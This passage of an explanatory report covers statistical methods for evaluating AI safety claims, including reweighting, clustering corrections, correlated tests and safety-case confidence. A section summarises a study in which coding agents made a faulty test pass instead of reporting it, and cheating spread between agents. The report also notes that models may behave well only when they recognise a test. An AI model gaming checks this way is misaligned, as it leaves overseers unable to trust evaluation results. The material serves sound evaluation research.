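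Fresh questions don't help if the developer can keep submitting new versions until one passes. An assistant with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of answering 3,000 random questions without a harmful response. If the developer submits ten such versions, each tested on its own fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The evaluator should agree on the number of attempts in advance, or require more evidence for later ones.

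### Aimed tests that still measure ordinary use

An evaluator who suspects a particular weakness can concentrate on it and still estimate the ordinary harm rate. The method is importance sampling, or reweighting. The evaluator tests risky questions more often than users ask them, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for this:

weight = probability of the question in ordinary use / probability of the question in the test

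harm rate ≈ sum of the weights of the failures / number of tests

Suppose questions about crushing slow-release tablets make up 0.1% of the questions users ask and get a dangerous answer 20% of the time. If the system gives no other dangerous answers, the overall rate of dangerous answers is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. A random sample would need about 15,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous answer.

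Now suppose the evaluator runs only 1,000 tests, drawing half from questions about crushed tablets and half from ordinary use. The system will fail about 100 of them. Questions about crushed tablets are 500 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each failure has a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Random sampling would need roughly 560,000 questions for the same precision and would cost more than $80,000 instead of $150.

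The estimate is much less stable if the evaluator has overlooked something. Questions on other subjects are only half as common in the test as in use, so each failure among them has a weight of about 2, and just one would raise the estimate from 0.0002 to 0.0022. One failure is too little to establish the higher rate, but the evaluator has to investigate it. If there are no such failures, the evaluator can conclude from the roughly 500 passes only that the harm rate on those subjects is probably below 0.6%, which is thirty times the estimate. The evaluator should report that bound alongside the estimate.

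This uncertainty affects how many tests to aim at the suspected weakness. The standard rule for stratified samples divides tests in proportion to each group's share of use multiplied by √[f(1 − f)], where f is the group's failure rate. By this rule, the even split above is best only if the system fails on about one in 6 million other questions. If it fails on one in 100,000, questions about crushed tablets should get 11% of the tests. An evaluator who has less trust in the rest of the system should therefore give more tests to ordinary questions.

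Safety researchers have used reweighting extensively for self-driving cars, where crashes are too rare to measure by ordinary driving. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) tested two driving systems on a simulated highway. The surrounding cars mostly behaved like those in recorded traffic, but at critical moments one could make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The researchers changed the odds for fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres. They then weighted each crash by how likely those manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic, relative to how likely they were in the test.

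For the second driving system, about 1 in 22 of the 400-metre tests ended in a crash, compared with about 1 in 6 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the tests, as did the rates for each of five types of crash. The first system needed 87,400 tests instead of 43.9 million to reach the chosen precision, about 500 times fewer. The second needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer.

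The saving varied a lot across repeated runs with different settings, averaging between about 240 and 390 times for the first system and between 15,000 and 62,000 times for the second. Both crash rates came from the same simulator, so their agreement shows that the weighting works but not that the simulated rate matches the rate on real roads.

Feng and colleagues recommend drawing half of the manoeuvres from natural traffic even at critical moments, in case their estimates of which manoeuvres are dangerous are wrong. This also gives any case that can cause harm in ordinary use some chance of appearing in the test, which an unbiased estimate requires.

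*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen without this precaution. In its example, a system fails if a normally distributed quantity is more than 4 standard deviations above the mean or more than 3 below it, but the tester aims only at high values. The true failure rate is about 1 in 720. The tester's estimate settles near 1 in 32,000, because tests centred on 4 standard deviations above the mean almost never produce the low values that cause failure. The usual error calculation makes this estimate look precise, so it gives the tester no warning.

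Reweighting can save tests only if the evaluator knows something about how the system behaves. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in a paper on adversarial safety tests for robots, consider a tester for whom every possible pattern of behaviour is equally likely. They prove that favouring risky-looking cases then brings no expected saving over other ways of sampling the same cases. Real systems are more predictable. For example, an assistant that confuses teaspoons will probably confuse tablespoons too. An evaluator should therefore be able to say why a group of questions seems risky before spending half the budget on it.

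The weights are often the hardest part of reweighting a language model's test results. Testers can estimate from logs how often patients ask about crushed tablets, but nobody knows how often a patient would write a particular forty-message role-play. The weights also multiply over a conversation, so if each of twenty messages is ten times as likely in the test as in use, the conversation's weight is 10 to the power −20 and its result contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Reweighting therefore suits aimed questions better than adaptive campaigns.

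The aimed questions also need to be worded the way real users would ask them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that ordinary rewording can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings. If the evaluator picks the riskiest wordings of the crushed-tablet questions but weights them only by topic, the estimated harm rate will be far too high.

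Researchers can reweight a model's answers instead of the questions. In the same study, they sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. The resulting estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This method requires access to the model's weights, which an outside evaluator may not have. It also estimates the risk for one question at a time, so the evaluator still needs a representative sample of questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) credits Wu and Hilton with introducing importance sampling over a language model's inputs, which addresses the problem of sampling questions.

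### A worked budget

Suppose the evaluator of the medicines assistant has $20,000 to check two claims, one about ordinary use and one about people practised at tricking the assistant. Because the developer expects to make one round of repairs, it makes sense to spend a little on finding faults first and save most of the money for measuring the repaired version.

| Stage | Tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
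| Before repairs | 3,000 random questions | $450 |
| Before repairs | 2,000 questions aimed at suspected weaknesses | $300 |
| Before repairs | 2 adversarial campaigns | $5,200 |
| After repairs | 15,000 fresh random questions | $2,250 |
| After repairs | 4 campaigns with new testers | $10,400 |

This leaves $1,400, enough for a pharmacist to read 280 flagged answers. Adversarial testing takes 84% of the money spent on tests but provides only six trials. The evaluator may want to change the later stages as results arrive.

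If the assistant's true harm rate is half the claimed limit, the 15,000 questions are enough, on average, to cut the odds that it exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. The four final campaigns are less useful for the second claim. If all four fail, that is strong evidence that fewer than nine in ten attackers could break the assistant. But an assistant that one in ten could break would still withstand all four 66% of the time, and the 95% upper bound on the attackers' success rate after four failures would be 53%.

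Moving all $3,000 from benign to adversarial tests would hardly help, because it would pay for only one more campaign. The developer can pay $75,400 for the 29 campaigns needed to support the claim that fewer than one in ten attackers would succeed. Otherwise, it can claim only that most attackers would fail, and accept that four campaigns are slightly too few to establish even that.

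## Correcting for test cases that resemble or influence one another

The 15,000 random questions in that budget count as 15,000 trials only if each is drawn independently from real use. Suppose the evaluator has just 300 real questions, and a language model writes 50 variations on each. An assistant that gives the right ibuprofen dose for one toddler will probably get most of the other 49 versions right too, so those passes add little evidence, and a clean result on all 15,000 is weaker evidence than it looks. The same problem arises when an evaluator puts different medicines into one template, rewords a question or asks it several times.

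### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, r, measures how alike the results are within a group of similar tests. For pass/fail tests with an overall failure rate p, it is

r = [chance that two tests from the same group both fail − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

If r is 0, a failure on one question gives no information about the others in its group. If r is 1, all the questions in a group pass or fail together. Even a small r matters when failures are rare. If p is 1% and r is 0.1, a question fails 10.9% of the time when another in its group has failed, instead of 1%.

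For groups of m tests, the standard correction divides the number of tests by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent tests that would carry as much information. Suppose the assistant passes 500 questions, 25 from each of 20 templates, and r is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is 500/3.4, or 147. The zero-failure bound on the harm rate rises from 0.6% to about 2%. With the same r, the 15,000 questions in groups of 50 would have an effective sample size of only about 2,500.

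By this formula, a single template can never count as more than 1/r independent tests. If r is 0.1, 20 templates count as at most 200 tests, even if a model fills in each one a thousand ways. Using more templates helps much more than filling in the same ones more ways. If the evaluator spreads the 500 questions over 100 templates, with five questions each, the effective sample size is 357.

### Why the correction is rough

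The design effect describes how much clustering widens the spread of an estimated failure rate. To interpret a clean result, the evaluator instead needs to know how often an unsafe assistant would pass every test. Kaur therefore treats the corrected sample size as a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model.

In that model, each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Questions from the same template are independent once its rate is fixed. If the average rate is p and s stands for (1 − r)/r, the chance that all m questions from one template pass is

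(1 − p) × [1 − sp/(s + 1)] × [1 − sp/(s + 2)] × … × [1 − sp/(s + m − 1)]

When r is 0.1, s is 9. The first question from a template counts in full, the tenth counts for about half as much, and the twenty-fifth for about a quarter. Together, the 25 questions count as about 12 independent ones. All 20 templates together count as about 247 independent questions, so the upper bound is 1.2% instead of 2%.

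This lower figure depends on the shape of the beta distribution, which may not describe the faults the evaluator is worried about. The teaspoon fault, for example, affects half of all spoon questions and no others. If some templates share a fault like this and the rest never fail, the same r of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.7%.

The table shows the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after 500 passes from 20 templates of 25.

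| r | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model | Bound if only some templates have a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 61 | 4.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 38 | 7.5% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The teaspoon fault corresponds to an r of about 0.5. For faults like this, the rough rule works well, but the beta-binomial bound is too low by almost half.

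When every test passes, r can't be calculated, because the results don't vary within or between templates and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The evaluator has to estimate r from tests that produced some failures, such as the same questions put to an earlier version or to a positive control. Without such data, the safest choice is to set r to 1, which counts each template as one test. Kaur asks evaluators to publish r, or an upper limit on it, but found that none of nine published disclosures about leading models gave enough information to work out how far the tests depended on one another.

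### How large the effect is in practice

Social scientists have long corrected for clustering, but the correction was still uncommon in AI evaluation when Miller (2024) applied it to Anthropic models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It multiplied the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an average score, by 3.05 on DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text. The multiplier was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The design effect is the square of this multiplier, so each DROP question provided about a ninth as much information as an independent one.

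Questions generated from a common source can be even more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, r averaged 0.90, so the whole test provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this similarity raised the margin of error for a model that scored 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. When the researchers counted each rule as one observation, they found no significant difference in any of the four closest comparisons between leading models.

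A result can still hold after correcting for clustering. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in 8,830 responses from Gemini models to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt were correlated (r = 0.171), so the full set was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, and the published margins of error should have been 2.3 times as wide. The main differences between model generations remained after the correction.

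Using the same prompts helps when comparing two versions of a system. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention in their answers, found that 2,400 responses were worth only 407 independent ones for comparisons between prompts. But sharing prompts made comparisons between models more precise, because every model faced the same easy and hard cases. Pairing therefore works for comparing this year's medicines assistant with last year's, as it does for comparing plain and attacked requests.

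The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a group. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) grouped paraphrases together, which reduced 195 prompt labels to 75 separate prompts. Dosing questions could be grouped by template, medicine or type of patient. If the assistant has the wrong maximum dose for codeine, it may fail codeine questions from every template, and grouping by template would put those related failures in separate groups. It is worth calculating the bound for each plausible grouping and reporting the highest.

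### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question provides some information because a language model's answers vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall verdict on the prompt 92.5% of the time.

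To estimate a failure rate across many questions, though, it is better to add new questions than to repeat existing ones. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. If the main cost is generating and grading answers, a repeat costs the medicines evaluator as much as a new question.

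Repeated runs add the least information at a temperature of zero, where a model almost always chooses its most likely next word. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at this setting. The repeats of each scenario were nearly identical, so treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a mistake if patients will use the assistant at a higher one. In Larsen's tests, 5% to 12% of prompts got different verdicts across five runs at a temperature of zero, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of one.

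Repeated ratings from an LLM judge are also correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the instructions. A judge that misreads a dose once will probably misread it again, so having a pharmacist check the item is more useful than collecting nine more ratings from the same judge.

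When evaluators sample each prompt repeatedly, they can also measure the failure rate per prompt or per response, and the two can differ widely. Suppose two assistants each give dangerous answers in 1% of responses. The first has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers any question, while the second always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest. If the evaluator asks each question 100 times and counts the questions that ever get a dangerous answer, the first assistant fails on about 63% of them and the second on 1%. Patients who ask once face the same average risk from both, but the first is much easier to break for an attacker who can keep retrying.

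The ranking of attacks can change for the same reason. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that worked less often on the first attempt had succeeded on more prompts by the fifteenth. They fitted a beta-binomial model to 100 attempts per prompt and used it to forecast the share of prompts on which an attack would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, these hold only for the kind of prompts used to make them.

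Published results don't always make clear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted as harmful whenever at least one of its five responses was, the total could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. A claim about how often users receive harmful answers needs the rate per response.

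### When one failure makes the next more likely

Tests can also depend on the ones that came just before them. If the evaluator asks twenty questions in one conversation and the assistant mistakes a child for an adult early on, many of the later doses may be wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers, the overall failure rate p and the chance λ that a failure is followed by another failure. To keep the overall rate at p, the chance of a failure straight after a pass has to be (1 − λ)p/(1 − p). The chance of n passes in a row is then

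(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n − 1)

The tests are independent when λ equals p, and an assistant with a harm rate p of 0.01 then has a 0.7% chance of passing 500 tests in a row. If λ is 0.9, the chance is about 60%, because failures come in runs averaging ten, so 500 tests contain half a run on average and often contain none. If λ is 1, the chance is 99% for any number of tests.

Starting a new conversation for every question removes the most obvious link between test cases, but others can remain. Salako and Zhao mention tests that are all unusually easy and checks that miss failures. Either can let an unreliable system pass many tests in a row.

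Since an evaluator rarely knows λ, Salako and Zhao calculate a conservative bound. The evaluator states how confident they are in the system before testing and how likely they think it is that failures tend to cluster. The bound is the lowest confidence that any set of detailed beliefs consistent with those statements would justify after the tests.

The main example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, whose target is no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If tests are independent, about 46,000 passes are enough for 99% confidence that the system meets the target. But for assessors who allowed a 5% chance that failures cluster, confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero as passes accumulated.

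In a simplified version of the calculation, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. In the worst case consistent with that belief, a good system fails exactly that often and a bad one fails just over once in 10,000 demands. The assessor also allows a 5% chance that the results are perfectly linked (λ = 1), and the worst case assigns all of that 5% to bad systems.

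| Passes in a row | Confidence in the target if tests are independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% chance of perfectly linked tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | 9% |

Even the good system would fail about five of 500,000 independent tests, so it is very unlikely to pass them all. A bad system whose tests are perfectly linked would pass them all nearly every time, so it better explains such a long clean record.

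The 9% is a pessimistic lower limit. If good systems were just as likely as bad ones to have perfectly linked tests, confidence would fall only to its starting value of about 75%, because such tests give almost no information about the failure rate. After a very long run of passes, an evaluator should therefore check whether the tests are linked before adding more.

Confidence doesn't collapse if the system might be fault-free. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider a simple nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is fault-free. A fault-free system can pass any number of tests, so confidence rises and then levels off, at about 93% if the assessor allows a 5% chance of linked tests. The medicines assistant almost certainly has faults, so the version in which confidence eventually falls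 applies to it.

The same paper shows that a clean record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. Perfectly linked results would be all passes or all failures, so a mixture rules out perfect linkage. In an example about self-driving cars, a few early failures followed by enough safe miles eventually bring the assessor close to certainty that the cars meet the target, whereas with no failures the conservative confidence eventually falls. However, each failure greatly increases the number of safe miles required, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor initially suspects too strongly that failures cluster, no number of safe miles is enough.

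An evaluator can get some of this benefit without waiting for the assistant to fail. Running the same questions and grader on a positive control, such as the old version with the teaspoon fault, should produce failures. If it doesn't, the evaluator has reason to distrust the assistant's clean record.

### Systems that influence one another

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's failure can cause another's. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code just to get past a test, and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made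 the faulty test pass.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in that record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

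Part of that gap could come from conditions that neighbours share, such as working on the same problem. Experiments that changed only what an agent saw provide stronger evidence of influence. In one, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

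The effect varied a lot between models and tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The network agents all used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and none of them cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Every task involved programming, so the percentages may not apply to advice about medicines.

Influence between agents greatly reduces the effective sample size. The 12 networks contained 2,292 agents, excluding the planted ones. If the correlation r within a network were only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 115 independent agents. Even agents who never see one another's work can be affected by something they share. In one experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated when their shared record was empty. Among agents who worked alone but read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of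 68 cheated. Testing more agents with the same instructions would not have revealed how much the cheating depended on that sentence.

Testing each agent separately makes the results more independent, but the harm rate it measures can differ from the rate when agents work together. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs many copies of the medicines assistant, which all read and add to the same notes. A copy working alone gives a dangerous answer to 1 question in 1,000, but after reading a wrong dose in the notes, it gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10. If 2% of questions come after such a note, the overall harm rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 1 in 340. Testing copies separately would give an estimate of about 1 in 1,000, however many tests the evaluator ran.

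To find the higher rate, the evaluator has to test whole teams, each starting with its own fresh notes, and count each team as one trial. Planting a wrong dose in some of the notes would show whether the error spreads. As with adversarial campaigns, a claim that fewer than one in ten teams would be affected requires 29 separate teams with no spread.

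## Combining benign and adversarial results that depend on each other

Suppose the medicines assistant passes a benign test set and then an adversarial one. If the two results are independent, the evaluator can multiply their likelihood ratios. If both sets share a weakness, such as a judge that misreads spoon measures, passing the second set adds less evidence than multiplying would suggest. Correcting for similar questions within each set doesn't account for this dependence between the sets.

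### Two passes and three different answers

In a made-up example, 1,000 unsafe assistants and 1,000 acceptable ones take both tests. Of the unsafe assistants, 400 pass the benign set and 200 pass the adversarial set. Of the acceptable ones, 950 pass the benign set and 900 pass the adversarial set. Among the acceptable assistants, passing one set is independent of passing the other, so 855 pass both. An evaluator picks one of the 2,000 assistants at random, so the odds that it is unsafe start out even, and the chosen assistant passes both tests.

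The chance that this assistant is unsafe depends on how many unsafe assistants pass both tests, which the separate pass rates don't determine. If the two results are independent for unsafe assistants, 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of them pass both, or 80. The chance that this assistant is unsafe is then 80/(80 + 855), or 8.6%. The number passing both might instead be 180 if unsafe assistants that pass one test tend to pass the other, or 20 if they tend to fail it.

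| | Independent | Tend to coincide | Tend to exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe assistants that pass both | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Chance of "unsafe" after two passes | 8.6% | 17.4% | 2.3% |
| Bits from the benign pass, coming first | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bits from the adversarial pass, coming second | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

To value the adversarial pass, the evaluator has to allow for the benign pass that came before it:

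ratio for the second pass = P(adversarial pass, given unsafe and a benign pass) / P(adversarial pass, given acceptable and a benign pass)

Of the 400 unsafe assistants that passed the benign set, 80 also pass the adversarial set if passes on the two sets are independent. The ratio of the unsafe to the safe pass rate is then 0.2/0.9 = 0.22, so an adversarial pass gives 2.2 bits of evidence for safety. If instead every unsafe assistant that passes the adversarial set also passes the benign one, 180 of the 400 pass both, the ratio is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5, and an adversarial pass gives only 1 bit.

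The order of the tests changes how much evidence each one provides but not the total. In the coinciding case, if the adversarial pass comes first, it provides the full 2.2 bits. The benign pass then adds only 0.08 bits, because 180 of the 200 unsafe assistants that pass the adversarial test also pass the benign one.

Whether two passes are independent can affect whether the assistant should be released. If an unsafe release is five times as bad as a needless delay, and the assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, release requires a likelihood ratio of 0.2 or lower. Two passes give 0.09 if they are independent but 0.21 if they coincide, which is too high.

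Dependence can also reverse the conclusion drawn from a mixed result. Suppose the assistant fails the benign set but passes the adversarial one. If passes on the two sets are independent, 120 unsafe assistants and 45 acceptable ones would get this result, so the assistant is 73% likely to be unsafe. If the passes coincide, only 20 unsafe assistants and the same 45 acceptable ones would, and the probability drops to 31%.

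Dependence between the test results matters much less here for the acceptable assistants. They pass each test so often that between 850 and 900 must pass both, so the answer in the coinciding case stays between 16.7% and 17.5%.

### Correlation across systems

Even though the two results are independent within each group, they correlate at 0.41 across all 2,000 assistants, because acceptable assistants tend to pass both tests and unsafe ones tend to fail both. Any two useful safety tests will correlate for this reason, and the likelihood ratios already account for it.

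The value of the second result changes only if the two results are conditionally dependent, meaning that they are still linked when we compare only safe systems or only unsafe ones. Among the unsafe assistants, the correlation between the results is zero if they are independent, 0.51 if passes on the two tests coincide, and −0.31 if no assistant passes both.

### What makes passes coincide

Using one judge for both sets is perhaps the easiest way to create conditional dependence. Suppose there is a 17% chance that the judge cannot recognise an unsafe assistant's fault, in which case the assistant passes every test. If the passes are otherwise independent and the overall pass rates stay at 40% and 20%, the unsafe assistant passes both sets about 18% of the time, as in the coinciding case. Further tests with the same judge could never bring the chance that the assistant is unsafe below about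 15%, because 17% of unsafe assistants would pass them all. Giving each set its own judge, with unrelated blind spots and the same pass rates, would reduce that chance after two passes from 17.4% to 8.6% without adding any questions.

An assistant with a fault can also pass both tests because it refuses too often. Suppose an assistant has the teaspoon fault but declines almost any question that contains a word such as "overdose" or "maximum". If the questions in both test sets rely on those words, it passes both without doing a teaspoon conversion. It still gives a wrong dose to a parent who types "how many spoons for my 2 year old".

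Training on the tests has a similar effect if the developer trained on the public collections that both sets came from. Training on only one set makes a pass on that set weaker evidence but doesn't link the two results. A model that recognises both sets as tests may also behave well on both and badly elsewhere.

Among unsafe assistants, passing one test tends to make passing the other less likely when the assistants have different flaws and each test catches a different one. One assistant may convert doses badly but resist every trick, while another does the arithmetic perfectly but accepts any user's claim to be a nurse. If few unsafe assistants avoid both flaws, few pass both tests. An adversarial set is therefore most useful when it targets faults the benign set would miss.

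### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers have long built critical systems from components of different designs, so that one mistake is less likely to disable them all. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, consider whether diverse arguments can similarly strengthen a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, work out the probabilities for an argument with two "legs".

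In Littlewood and Wright's example, the claim is that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The testing leg is a run of about 4,600 tests without a failure. It relies on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The other leg is a proof that the software meets its specification, so it relies on the specification being right. Littlewood and Wright assume the worst about mistakes, namely that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that every system passes verification against a wrong specification. They call the remaining probability that the claim is false the "doubt".

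With one set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%. Both together leave 4.5%, which is much lower but still above the 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give.

The result depends heavily on whether the oracle and the specification are wrong together. In another example, an expert sees a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The combined doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right in those cases, but 9.8%, about 450 times as high, if it is always wrong in them. With a weaker link, where the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong and there is a 10% chance that both are, testing alone leaves a doubt of 7.4% and adding the proof only lowers it to 6.2%.

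For the medicines assistant, a table of maximum doses could make the benign and adversarial results depend on each other. If the developer uses the table to design the assistant and the evaluator uses it to mark both test sets, a wrong entry for codeine would produce wrong answers that both tests mark as correct.

Littlewood and Wright also found that a favorable result from a second leg can lower confidence, and this can happen with the two test sets. An assistant that has passed only the adversarial set has an 18.2% chance of being unsafe. Suppose every unsafe assistant that passes the adversarial set also passes the benign one. Acceptable assistants pass the benign set only 95% of the time, so unsafe assistants are now slightly more likely to pass it, and a benign pass raises the chance that the assistant is unsafe to 19.0%.

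Littlewood and Wright give a more dramatic example with the testing leg alone. An expert starts 99.6% confident in the claim, and the system then passes 17,921 tests. Confidence falls to 67%, because the expert now sees a 47% chance that the oracle is wrong, up from 0.6%. Such a long run of passes is easier to explain if the oracle misses failures, much as a very long clean record made linked tests more plausible in Salako and Zhao's work. Littlewood and Wright searched for parameter values that produced such effects, and take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these.

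### When varied evidence confirms more

When an evaluator doesn't know whether the judges are reliable, two passes from different judges aren't always more convincing than two from the same judge. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

In a simplified version of their model, a judge is reliable with probability ρ and then always gives the right verdict. Otherwise it passes any system with probability a, whether or not the system is safe. The likelihood ratios for two passes are

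one judge used twice: (1 − ρ)a² / [ρ + (1 − ρ)a²]

two independent judges: {(1 − ρ)a / [ρ + (1 − ρ)a]}²

Suppose the assistant is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, a judge has a 20% chance of being reliable (ρ = 0.2), and an unreliable judge passes 90% of systems (a = 0.9). The chance that the assistant is unsafe is 43% after two passes from the same judge and 38% after one pass from each of two judges, so variety helps, as expected. But if an unreliable judge passes only 20% of systems, the chance is 12% with the same judge and 16% with two. An unreliable judge would then rarely pass the assistant twice, so two passes are evidence that the judge is reliable. In this model, using one judge twice is better whenever (1 − ρ)(1 − a) is more than a half.

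Variety will usually help safety evaluators. A judge that cannot recognise a fault passes nearly every system that has it, so a is close to 1. If a is exactly 1, a second pass from the same judge adds nothing. A judge that raises false alarms at random is different, but a clean result on 520 answers nearly rules out such a judge.

### Combining confidence in a safety case

People who write safety cases often have to combine their confidence in several claims rather than raw test results. The right formula depends on whether the overall claim requires all of the smaller claims to be true or whether each smaller claim is a separate reason to believe it.

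In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied an argument that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. The argument holds only if all its parts do. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within the next five, and the developer must shut the system down within one more. Including supporting assumptions, the argument has seven components, and the researchers gave each one an illustrative confidence between 60% and 90%.

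Barrett and colleagues compared two formulas for combining the confidence in each of seven components into an overall confidence. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 17%. The other formula adds up the doubts (1 minus each confidence) and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts total 1.5, so the result is negative and they round it up to zero. The formulas nearly agree when confidence is high. To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3% under either formula, which Barrett and colleagues expect to be very hard to achieve.

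Multiplying is correct if the claims are independent, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these claims aren't. The same team, budget and research may support all three steps, and a quick update leaves more time for the shutdown. Neither formula accounts for these dependencies. Both also penalise thoroughness, since adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total.

Summing doubts gives a lower limit on confidence that holds under any dependence between the claims, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) correctly explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. The limit is exact when no two claims can fail together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that this method also assumes independence. Bloomfield and Rushby also rework the cyberattack example, in which the confidence in each later step is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Multiplying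 the three figures (0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 22%) is therefore exact without assuming independence. They leave out one supporting assumption, which is why their result is 22% rather than 17%.

Bloomfield and Rushby previously proposed both formulas but no longer recommend either for general use. They compare several alternatives on an example with three claims held at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the claims support the conclusion | Formula | Combined confidence |
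|---|---|---|
| All needed, any dependence | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% (lower limit) |
| All needed, independent | Product of the confidences | 61% |
| All needed, each step making the next more likely | Product of the conditional confidences | 76% |
| Separate reasons for one claim, fully overlapping | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Separate reasons for one claim, independent | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

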